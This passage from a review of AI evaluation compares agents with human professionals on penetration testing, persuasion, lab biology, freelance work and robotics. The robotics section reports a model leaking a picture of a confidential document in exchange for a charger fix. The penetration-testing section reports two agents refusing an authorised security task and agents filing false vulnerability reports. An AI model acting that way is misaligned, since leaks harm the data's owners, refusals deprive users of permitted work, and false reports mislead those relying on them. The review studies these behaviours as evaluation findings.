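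Lin and colleagues recruited ten security professionals, paid each $2,000 and asked for about ten hours of work within four days. People and agents worked from the same kind of virtual machine, with a standard set of security tools. They reported each weakness they found, and the researchers scored it for technical difficulty and potential harm.

Six of the agent set-ups already existed. Lin and colleagues also built their own harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to several sub-agents at once and a separate module checks their findings before submission. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used a mixture of supervising models and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

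| Agent | Cybench score | Place among the 15 with findings | Reports submitted | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | Not reported | 2nd | 11 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 7th | 11 | 55% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | Not reported | 11th | 7 | 57% |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 14th | 7 | 57% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 15th | 5 | 80% |

*The ten professionals took the other places. All figures come from Lin and colleagues.*

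The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank depends only slightly on how the researchers weighted difficulty and harm, since it would also have come second on harm alone and third on difficulty alone.

An evaluator who used only Cybench would have concluded that the harness made little difference. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 48.6 per cent and CyAgent 45.9 per cent, which fits 18 and 17 of the 37 challenges. On the live network, ARTEMIS came seventh and CyAgent came last. Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge but helps a model plan and keep going in a large system, which a challenge on a single machine hardly needs. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours and Codex after less than 20 minutes.

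Three other agents found nothing. One stalled early, and the other two, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without any refusals, so the results of the two agents that refused are evidence about their set-up, not about what the models can do.

### Working without a screen

The agents used a command line, while the professionals also had a web browser. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that gave them control of a Windows machine through a web page. ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same software and missed the serious one. It also reported successful logins when it had only been sent back to the login page, a mistake anyone looking at the page would have avoided.

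In one case, the command line helped ARTEMIS. Six professionals found a flaw in a server with a modern web page, but none found the same flaw in an older server because their browsers would not load its outdated page. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into the older server from the command line. An evaluator who had forced everyone to use the same browser would have missed this difference.

False reports were the agents' clearest weakness. Eight of the ten professionals submitted none, while five of the 11 reports from ARTEMIS with GPT-5 were invalid. The scoring formula does not penalize false reports. That suits a test of what an intruder could do, since an intruder loses little from a failed attempt. But a company hiring a tester has to pay somebody to check every report, so its test should subtract points for each false one.

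Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found but it had missed, and it found each at least once. The agent could apparently exploit these flaws but had trouble noticing them. A developer could plausibly fix that with a better harness or a model that can use a browser.

The study has serious limits. It was shorter than a typical penetration test, which usually lasts one to two weeks, and either side might have gained more from the extra time. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions that they would normally have blocked, so the study measured how well people and agents find weaknesses but not whether they could do it unnoticed. The top-scoring professional had also studied the network from outside before getting a machine.

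Ten people are too few for hypothesis tests, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. If the mixed version of ARTEMIS were as good as a typical participant, it would still have come first or second out of 11 about 18 per cent of the time (2/11). The result makes it unlikely that the agent was far below professional level, but it can't show that the agent was better than most professionals.

The models also date from 2025, and scores on narrow benchmarks have risen since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4 per cent on the harder ExploitGym. Both benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit known flaws. ARTEMIS had more trouble noticing flaws than exploiting them, so even a perfect score doesn't measure the part of the job where people had the advantage. It does suggest that agents would do better in a repeat of the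 university study.

### Debate champions on a chat screen

Fraudsters and campaigners who work by text message need only text, so a text-only test of persuasion already has the right interface. Its designers still have to decide who the human persuaders are, how fast each side may write, and what counts as success.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, varied all three in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. They measured persuasion as the change in agreement compared with a control group that chatted about a non-political topic.

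| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, using a tool built around the AI | 4.1 |

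The elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues and could earn prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool showed the debaters what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but did not make them significantly more persuasive.

The AI would also have beaten random online workers, but testing it against experts cut its lead by nearly half and ruled out the objection that the humans were unskilled or did not care. That matters to anyone worried about AI replacing professional persuaders, because a win over crowd workers would not show that AI can beat professionals.

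Matching the speed of writing changed the result much more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Unlike many null results, this one is precise enough to count as a tie, because the interval excludes a difference of two points in either direction.

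The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether people felt lied to.

The restricted version supports the claim that this AI argues about as well as a trained debater who writes at the same pace. The unrestricted version is the better guide to danger, since nobody running a fraud or a campaign has a reason to slow the AI down. But it may exaggerate the AI's lead, because the platform blocked pasting and did not let human persuaders type while waiting for a reply. Real campaigners can paste in prepared answers.

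A change in a rating is also easier to produce than a change in behaviour. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for years. Compared with the control group, people gave an average of 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI. Donations therefore ranked the AI and the canvassers in the same order as the opinion test, although giving a few pence is very different from voting or making a large payment.

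Most of the effect on opinions also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

These experiments matched humans and AI only in text. Canvassers presumably do most of their work by speaking, so typing may have taken away some of what makes them good at it. The experiments can't show whether a human or an AI would be more persuasive on a doorstep or in a phone call from someone claiming to be a bank clerk, or whether an AI could out-persuade a person's friend or doctor.

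### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology provides the sharpest contrast between text and physical work, but the main study there, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was an uplift study and did not test an agent working alone. All the participants were human, and the only planned difference between them was whether they could ask language models for help.

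The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, both groups worked on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group the methods. The assessors received the groups' samples mixed together, so they did not know which group had produced each one.

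Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells, 68.8 per cent compared with 55.3 per cent, but this difference was not quite significant either.

Text benchmarks from the same period had looked much more alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of practical virology questions on which the leading model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. In the paper's own study, 57 novices worked at a computer on eight sets of biology tasks, some with language models of the same generation as in the laboratory trial and others with only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate. They also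 beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

Hong and colleagues' trial was too small to show that the models gave no help. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks combined, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

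The interval for the computer tasks runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the two intervals come close but do not overlap. The studies measured different things, accuracy on questions and completion of laboratory work, in different groups of people. Even so, they are fairly good evidence that the models helped much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws the same conclusion from them.

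Part of the reason is that laboratory work depends on skills that people struggle to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Novices also often don't know what to ask, or can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, while experts write most benchmark questions in precise technical language. Two-fifths of the participants with language models never uploaded a picture of their work.

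The gap also appeared in the computer study, so some of it comes from the users and not the laboratory. In that study, language models working alone often scored higher than novices using language models, who were evidently not using them as effectively as they could. A benchmark that tests the model by itself can therefore overstate what a novice would achieve with it, even when the whole task is text. It may better predict how an agent would perform without a novice, but at a laboratory bench that agent would need a robot or a person to carry out its instructions.

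Text scores suggested that novices with a chatbot could do work once reserved for experts, but in the laboratory trial, beginners using mid-2025 models benefited modestly at most. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Both the models and people's skill with them have improved since, and the review suggests that users with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices.

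### Freelance projects that clients paid for

The closest thing to Ng's remote worker is a benchmark of paid freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), partly because rapid progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning had left it unclear how much real work AI could do. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork. They include building a 3D model of a ring, drawing a floor plan and animating an advertisement. The median project took a person 11.5 hours.

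An agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with what the freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. In July 2026, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that the evaluators had been able to score. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 per cent for the full set of projects. By 10 November 2026, Fable 5.2 led with 41.3 per cent, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 had 21.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra had 20.8 per cent.

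Some of the rise comes from the harness. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. For the July results, the researchers allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. They also gave the agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, which they could operate by screen and mouse as well as by command line, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. With these changes, the scores better measure what the newer models can do, but it is harder to tell how much the models themselves improved.

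The automation rate is also hard to compare with human ability, because nobody reports how often a second freelancer would match the first. Suppose two freelancers are equally good, and evaluators judge their work equal on a fifth of projects and prefer each one's work on half of the rest. The second would be "at least as good" on 60 per cent of projects. An agent with 41.3 per cent would then be 19 points behind an equally skilled human, rather than the 59 points implied by a benchmark of 100 per cent. The true figure could be higher than 60, or it could be lower because the researchers kept only work of professional quality, which some freelancers would fail to match.

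The evaluators aren't blind either, because they know which work is the professional reference. Scale Labs reports 94.4 per cent agreement between them, using a majority vote of three. But when only 2.5 per cent of projects pass, two judges would agree about 95 per cent of the time by chance. The same level of agreement would be much stronger evidence of reliable judging now that the best agent completes two projects in five successfully.

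The benchmark leaves out work that involves talking to clients, so Ng's own example of a call centre would not qualify. It also excludes physical work and projects whose results take a long time to judge. Within those limits, its results in 2025 differed sharply from those of cheaper tests. Models were already doing well on difficult exam questions but failed nearly every freelance project.

### An AI judge that couldn't open the files

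Evaluating a 3D model or a film by hand is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge. It opened the agent's work and the human's in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness until its combined pass rate for four older models was about the same as the human evaluators' rate of 3.3 per cent. They then used it to evaluate two newer models.

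| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | About 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | About 2.3 times |

One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the model and look around it to catch this. The Center for AI Safety points out that operating such software is hardest for current agents, so an AI judge tends to share the weaknesses of the agents it grades.

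The AI judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. That makes it useful for tracking which models are improving, but not for deciding whether one has reached a professional standard.

### GDPval and OSWorld

OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, GDPval, produced very different results for office work at about the time the Remote Labor Index appeared. In its first results, experts judged the best model's work to be as good as or better than a professional's on a little under half of the tasks. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference to the content and context of the tasks. Most GDPval tasks ask for a self-contained document, spreadsheet or set of slides, while many freelance projects require specialist software and multiple files that have to fit together.

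OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, differs from both because it tests whether an agent can operate a computer, not whether its work would satisfy a client.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Brief and files; desktop and command line | Request and reference files; no set desktop | Ordinary desktop, by screen and mouse |
| Human comparison | One freelancer's finished work for each project | One professional's finished work for each task | People who did the same desktop tasks |
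| Scoring rule | Evaluators decide if a client would accept it | Experts compare the two without knowing who made which | A program checks the computer's final state |

OSWorld comes closest to a matched interface, and its original version has a true human baseline, with people completing about 72 per cent of the tasks. But its tasks are short, and a program can check only results specified beforehand. GDPval uses work of real value and has the blind judge that the Remote Labor Index lacks, but it doesn't make the agent use the professional's software. A high GDPval score is therefore good evidence that an agent can write a report, but weaker evidence that it could do the professional's job using the same software.

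GDPval also has a cheaper automated grader. According to the Center for AI Safety, it agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than they agree with one another, and OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute. This gap is not directly comparable to a threefold error in a pass rate, because it measures agreement on single comparisons. A grader that is wrong on 5 per cent of projects would double a true pass rate of 5 per cent if all its mistakes favoured the agent.

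### Predicting an expensive result from a cheap one

A sceptic could still doubt that matched tests are needed, because models that improve on one benchmark usually improve on others. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that benchmarks with different labels rank models similarly, so perhaps one cheap benchmark would predict scores on expensive ones well enough. The Remote Labor Index gives this argument some support.

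| Developer | Automation rate, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5, 2.1%; Opus 4.5, 3.8%; Opus 4.6, 4.2%; Opus 4.8, 8.3%; Fable 5, 15.8%; Fable 5.1, 17.9%; Opus 5.5, 21.3%; Fable 5.2, 41.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 1.7%; GPT-5.2, 2.5%; GPT-5.5, 6.3%; GPT-6 Astra, 20.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.8%; Gemini 3 Pro, 1.3%; Gemini Argon 4, 17.1% |

*Rates come from Scale Labs and, for the five newest models, Welingelichte Kringen. GPT-5.2 has a second result of 2.1% at another setting.*

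Within each company, newer models scored higher, so release dates alone would have predicted the order. The Decoder points to Gemini 3 Pro as an exception across companies, because it scored 1.3 per cent, below much older systems. But that is three projects out of 240, and the 2.5 per cent that led at launch is six, so the difference could easily be chance.

However, predicting how agents rank is much easier than predicting how well they perform, and the claims that matter most are about performance. An employer wants to know whether an agent can do most of the work, and a safety evaluator wants to know whether it is as capable as an expert intruder. Suppose a project has 30 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes about 4 per cent of projects (0.9³⁰). At 95 per cent it finishes 21 per cent, and at 98 per cent it finishes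 55 per cent. On a test of single steps, the agent's score would rise by only eight points while its completion rate for whole projects rose by about 50.

In this example the narrow benchmark score does predict the matched test score, but only for somebody who already knows how many steps a project has and how they fit together. That structure is less clear in real work. METR's time horizon relies on the pattern that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern in the freelance projects and did not find it, as the agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with human time. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly but the models cannot do it, while the models can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours. A forecast of freelance work based on software tasks would have wrongly assumed that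 success rates fall as human time increases.

Benchmarks are also less useful when models' scores are close. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Fable 5 scored 60. On GDPval-AA, the firm's version of GDPval, Opus 5 led by more than 100 Elo points. A 100-point lead means that the stronger model should win about 64 per cent of comparisons. A company choosing between the two for office work would have learnt little from the overall index.

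A benchmark score used to predict an agent's result in a matched test also has to come from the same harness. Two agents built on GPT-5 scored almost the same on Cybench but finished eight places apart on the university network. Each agent ran only once, so luck may account for part of that gap. But a general index that gives GPT-5 a single score could not have predicted any gap between them.

An evaluator can deal with some of these problems by running both kinds of test on a few models, fitting a curve to the results, and using the cheaper test to estimate results for the models in between. This works best for small updates to the same model in the same harness. Extrapolating further can be unreliable. The makers of the AI judge of freelance work fitted it to human verdicts on four models, and it was wrong by a factor of two to three on the next two.

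## Testing robots through the controls a human operator uses

The benchmarks of freelance and office work leave out physical tasks, for which an agent needs a robot. In a matched-operator test with a robot, the human operator works by teleoperation, controlling the same robot at a distance through its cameras and controls. A billing clerk uses much the same screen in the test as at work, but someone who normally clears tables with two hands has to use only a gripper and a pair of cameras to match the agent.

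The operator should sit in another room. An operator standing next to the robot can hear a cup scrape against a shelf or look behind a box, which the agent can't do unless the robot has the sensors for it. The operator and the agent also need the same limits on speed and force, and the same rule about whether anyone may pick up a dropped cup.

The evaluator has to choose the level at which the human and the AI agent give commands. At the lowest level, they set the position of each joint many times a second. At a higher level, they choose actions such as "drive forward 20 centimetres" or "go to this point on the map", and the robot's software works out what the motors should do. They can also write a program and let it run. Most people learn to use a joystick quickly but take a long time to learn to write robot code. A language model may find the code easier than the joystick, so the choice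 of level can determine which one performs better.

### How much of the shortfall is the robot's

Suppose the task is to put cups from a table into a dishwasher rack. A person succeeds 98 per cent of the time with bare hands and 80 per cent of the time when controlling the robot, while the agent succeeds 50 per cent of the time with the same robot and controls. The person's 18-point drop reflects the robot and its controls, and the further 30-point drop reflects the change of controller from person to agent. Without the 80 per cent figure, an evaluator might blame the agent for the whole 48-point gap.

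A restaurant owner choosing between paying a dishwasher and buying a robot should compare the human worker's 98 with the agent's 50, while a researcher measuring the agent's skill should compare the human operator's 80 with that 50. For a safety evaluator, the 80 matters by itself because it shows that the hardware can already succeed that often, so better software could raise the agent's score by at least 30 points on the same robot.

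The split is only approximate, because the same robot doesn't handicap people and agents equally. If the video arrives half a second late and the gripper moves at 20 centimetres a second, the gripper is 10 centimetres past where the operator sees it. People cope by moving a little, stopping and waiting for the picture to catch up. A program that runs on the robot itself avoids most of this delay. Clumsy controls also handicap people more than programs. An operator whose joystick moves one joint at a time has to work out which joints will bring the gripper to the cup, while a program trained on those joints outputs the joint commands directly.

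Some of the 18 points may therefore come from people's trouble with the controls rather than the robot's limits. With better controls, the operator might succeed 90 per cent of the time. The robot would then account for 8 points and the agent for 40, although neither had changed. If the agent later reached 95 per cent, that would show that 90 per cent was not the robot's limit either.

Delay sometimes hurts the agent more, since a large language model may take several seconds to choose each command. Evaluators can measure this effect by testing the operators with a second set of controls, or with an added delay, and reporting how much the 80 changes.

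### Six errands for a wheeled robot

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs compared language models with people who steered the same robot. Some robot makers use a language model to plan and a second model to turn the plans into arm and gripper movements. Sharrock and colleagues wanted to test only the planning, so they chose a robot too simple to need the second model. It has wheels, a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms.

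The models chose from a short list of actions. They could drive a set distance, turn, wait, take a photo, look at a map, go to a point on the map, return to the charger, or exchange messages with people in the office. Three human operators had the same tools on a web page. Nobody had told them the tasks or the building's layout beforehand. Each of six models attempted each task five times.

| Task | Requirement | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All six models | Operators |
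|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Find the packages left near the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Infer | Say which package probably contains butter | 40% | 43% | 100% |
| Absence | Notice that the customer has left their desk, and ask or keep looking | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait | Stay until the customer confirms taking the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan | Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 40% | 20% | 100% |
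| Pass the butter | Collect it in the kitchen, deliver it and return to the charger within 15 minutes | 40% | 27% | 100% |
| Average | | 40% | 27% | 95% |

*The column for all six models averages the rates that Sharrock and colleagues report for each.*

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, succeeding in 40 per cent of runs, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37 per cent, GPT-5 with 30, Gemini ER 1.5 with 27, Grok 4 with 23 and Llama 4 Maverick with 7. Google had trained Gemini ER 1.5 specially for robots, and Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this training didn't help. Their evidence is weak, since Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 runs and Gemini ER 1.5 in 8 of 30.

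The models failed in different ways. Grok 4 went back to its charger within six seconds of announcing that the butter had arrived, before anyone could have picked the butter up. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the right package as the likely one, but overshot while turning to get a better view and got lost. In the planning task, models picked points in a straight line to the kitchen regardless of the walls. Claude Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 60 per cent of these runs, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because repeated failed moves sometimes made the robot drift round the corner. Scoring only the robot's final position would have credited the model with planning.

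In successful runs, the models finished faster than the operators on every task. Sharrock and colleagues expected this because they had designed the interface for language models. That design makes the operators' higher success rates more convincing, since the controls suited them less. However, memory may have helped the operators, who could remember where the kitchen was from one task to the next, while the researchers cleared each model's context between tasks.

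Besides assigning harmless errands, the researchers tested whether the robot would do something undesirable under pressure. When its battery was low, they offered to fix its charger in exchange for a picture of an open laptop showing a confidential document. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, perhaps without realising that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the text on the screen but said exactly where the laptop was. These are single anecdotes, but they show why an evaluator should record more than whether the robot completes its errand.

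### How little three operators establish

On most of the tasks, the human score of 100 per cent is based on three successes in three tries. Operators with a true success rate of only 37 per cent would still succeed in all three tries about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 5 per cent standard, this result is therefore compatible with any true rate from 37 to 100 per cent.

On the planning task, the operators succeeded in all three of their attempts and Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in three of its five. If those six successes were randomly distributed among the eight attempts, all three operators would succeed 36 per cent of the time. So the task provides almost no evidence that people are better at it than Claude, even setting aside the researchers' doubts about Claude's luck. The absence task provides much stronger evidence, because all three operators passed it and the models failed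 all 30 of their runs.

The overall gap is also too wide to be luck. The human average of 95 per cent fits 17 successes in 18 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 12 in 30. But 18 attempts by three people are too few to show whether typical operators would average 95 per cent or 80. The human figures are not entirely consistent either. Sharrock and colleagues give 67 per cent for the waiting task in their results, 50 per cent in their discussion of limitations and 100 per cent for social tasks in their conclusion. Only 67 fits the reported average. The researchers took the operators' trouble with the waiting task as a sign that the messaging arrangements were confusing even for people.

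### Fetching a ball by hand and by program

All six models in Butter-Bench date from 2025, so its 40 per cent result is weak evidence of what current models can do. In June 2026, *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, on a robot dog and compared it with people who had used the same kind of robot the year before.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes that earlier experiment, in which two teams of employees, eight people in total and none of them robotics experts, were asked to make a robot dog bring back a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. The experiment was an uplift study, but it also unintentionally tested the controls. In the opening task, both teams steered the robot by hand. The team with Claude had the only physical controller, while the other team had to download a phone app, and the team with Claude was faster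 without using Claude. Later, both teams wrote their own control programs. The team with Claude took longer, but its program streamed video from the robot, which made steering much easier than with the other team's occasional still pictures.

Ilie and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 the programming tasks without a human partner. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and gave approval to run commands and to move to the next task.

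| | Steering the robot to the ball by hand | Time for the four programming tasks that both teams finished | Programming the robot to fetch the ball by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | Succeeded | 361 minutes | Did not succeed |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | Succeeded | 181 minutes | Did not succeed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | Not tested | Under 10 minutes | Did not succeed |

Opus 4.7 was clearly far faster than the teams at connecting to the robot's sensors and writing programs for it. The size of its lead is less informative, because the teams were newcomers working for a single day, and experienced robot programmers would have been harder to beat. The team without Claude spent so long trying to connect that the organisers gave it a hint.

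Ilie and colleagues write that people could nudge the ball to its target by hand, while Claude struggled to control it. They explain that people notice when the ball goes off course, relate the error to their last command and adjust the next one. This is plausible, but people and Claude used different controls. People steered as they watched, while Claude had to write a program to steer the ball. People also failed when they had to write such a program. A matched test would let Claude watch the video and send the same commands as the hand controller, one at a time. Claude's slow responses might then become the main difficulty.

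One researcher with more robotics experience did program the robot to fetch the ball. Like the operator's 80 per cent in the dishwasher example, this shows that the hardware wasn't the obstacle.

### Racing against human pilots

Unlike a robot that stands still between commands, a racing drone doesn't give a slow agent time to think. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced an autonomous drone called Swift against three human champions. The pilots had a week to practise on the track and flew with goggles that showed them video from the drone. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, but Swift and the pilots received different sensory information.

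| | Swift | Human pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images a second | 30 | 120 |
| Motion sensor | Yes | No, and a pilot on the ground can't feel the drone move |
| Average delay between sensing and acting | 40 milliseconds | 220 milliseconds |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races and recorded the fastest time. Its 60 per cent win rate has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 39 to 79 per cent, so the races show that Swift flew at roughly the champions' level, but they don't establish that it would beat them in the long run.

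The difference in delay is 180 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 3.6 metres. Most of the difference is human reaction time, and an evaluator who wants to know who wins races should leave it in, just as the refund company would count an agent's freedom from fatigue. The motion sensor, however, is a difference in the interface, and we can't say how much of the result it explains without testing a version of Swift that lacks it or giving pilots a display with the same readings.

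In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in Abu Dhabi using one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor. This result and Swift's earlier one show a narrow skill that no written exam could measure. Swift had learnt only one track and had not been trained to recover from a crash, whereas a human pilot could keep racing after a crash if the drone still worked.

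### Telling a person from a program by movement

Judges can recognize a robot immediately by its body, so an identification test has to hide the body or let a human use the same one. *One Dimensional Turing-Like Handshake Test for Motor Intelligence* (Karniel, Avraham and colleagues, 2010) hides it. The judge shakes hands by holding a stylus attached to a robotic arm, which may be moved by a person holding another stylus or by a computer model of a handshake. The judge feels two handshakes and says which is more human-like.

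The judge can also grade models that fail, by comparing them with blends of a real person's movement and random noise. The grade is the share of human movement in the blend that feels as human as the model. For example, a model that feels as human as a blend of 60 per cent human movement and 40 per cent noise gets 0.6. Unlike a pass or fail result, this grade can show that one unsuccessful model is closer to human than another.

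In *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine in a nonverbal Turing test*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022) tested participants in pairs. One participant sat beside iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, and both the participant and the robot pressed buttons in response to signals on a screen. Sometimes the other participant controlled iCub's button presses from another room, and at other times a program did, with reaction times that stayed within the human range. The participant beside the robot had to judge whether a person or a program was controlling it.

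Participants recognised human control more often than chance, but they couldn't reliably recognise the program. The program's reaction times did not have a human-like distribution, so a statistical analysis of the full log might well have identified the program.

Shaking hands and pressing a button are a tiny part of what a robot must do to pass Harnad's Total Turing Test. An iCub robot that presses a button with human-like timing may still be unable to pick up a cup.

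### Blind comparisons at seven universities

Robot researchers usually compare their systems with one another rather than with human operators, but some of their methods would suit a matched-operator test. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) compared seven policies (programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements). Evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same model of robot arm, with a gripper and several cameras.

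Each evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, picks the better one and explains why. The evaluators have some of the freedom of Ng's judge because they invent the tasks. This freedom doesn't make the comparison unfair, because both policies in a pair attempt the same task.

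To turn the choices into a ranking, Atreya and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ. The chance that policy A beats policy B is

*P*(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B),

where σ is the same function as in METR's time-horizon equation. Equal abilities give one half, and a difference of 1 gives about 73 per cent. The model assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions. But if a task is so hard that both policies nearly always fail, the better one has little chance to show it. The researchers therefore added terms for the difficulty of different groups of tasks and for how well each policy suits them.

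They collected 612 comparisons. As a check, they also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs, and ranked all seven by average progress. The ranking from the blind pairs matched this full ranking more closely than the ranking from a conventional test did, in which each policy attempts a fixed set of 17 tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check favored the blind pairs, since the full ranking used the same tasks as they did and the conventional test used others. Still, 17 tasks is a small sample for a robot meant to handle anything on a table.

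RoboArena has no human operators, so it can rank the policies but can't show whether the best performs nearly as well as a person. Adding people would take a fairly small change, because each policy runs on a remote server and the evaluator receives only its network address. An operator with a screen and a hand controller could connect through such an address, receive the same images and instruction, and send commands back. The evaluator would then score human and machine runs without being told which was which.

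Evaluators might still guess from the movements whether a person or a program is controlling the robot. In the study by Atreya and colleagues, evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but preferred the one that moved more swiftly or confidently. A hesitant person who gets every cup into the rack could therefore lose on preference to a smooth program that does the same, so a performance verdict should rest on the progress scores. The study also found the delay from distant servers negligible when the objects stay still, but Atreya and colleagues expect faster tasks to need programs running on site. For those tasks, the human operator would have to work from a room nearby.

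### Resets, wear and safety stops

An evaluator can restore a virtual computer from a saved copy, but someone has to reset a real table by hand, and the cups may end up two centimetres from where they were, or in different light. RoboArena avoids part of this problem by requiring a close match only within each pair of runs. A matched-operator test can do the same by having the agent and an operator attempt each scene back to back. The order should be random, because whoever goes second has less battery charge and perhaps a slightly disturbed table.

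Robots also wear out. If the operators do all their runs in March and the agent does all its runs in June, gripper pads worn smooth in the meantime could lower the agent's score by several points. Alternating their runs spreads the wear over both. In Butter-Bench, Sharrock and colleagues started every run from the same position with enough charge, and kept the lighting and obstacles constant.

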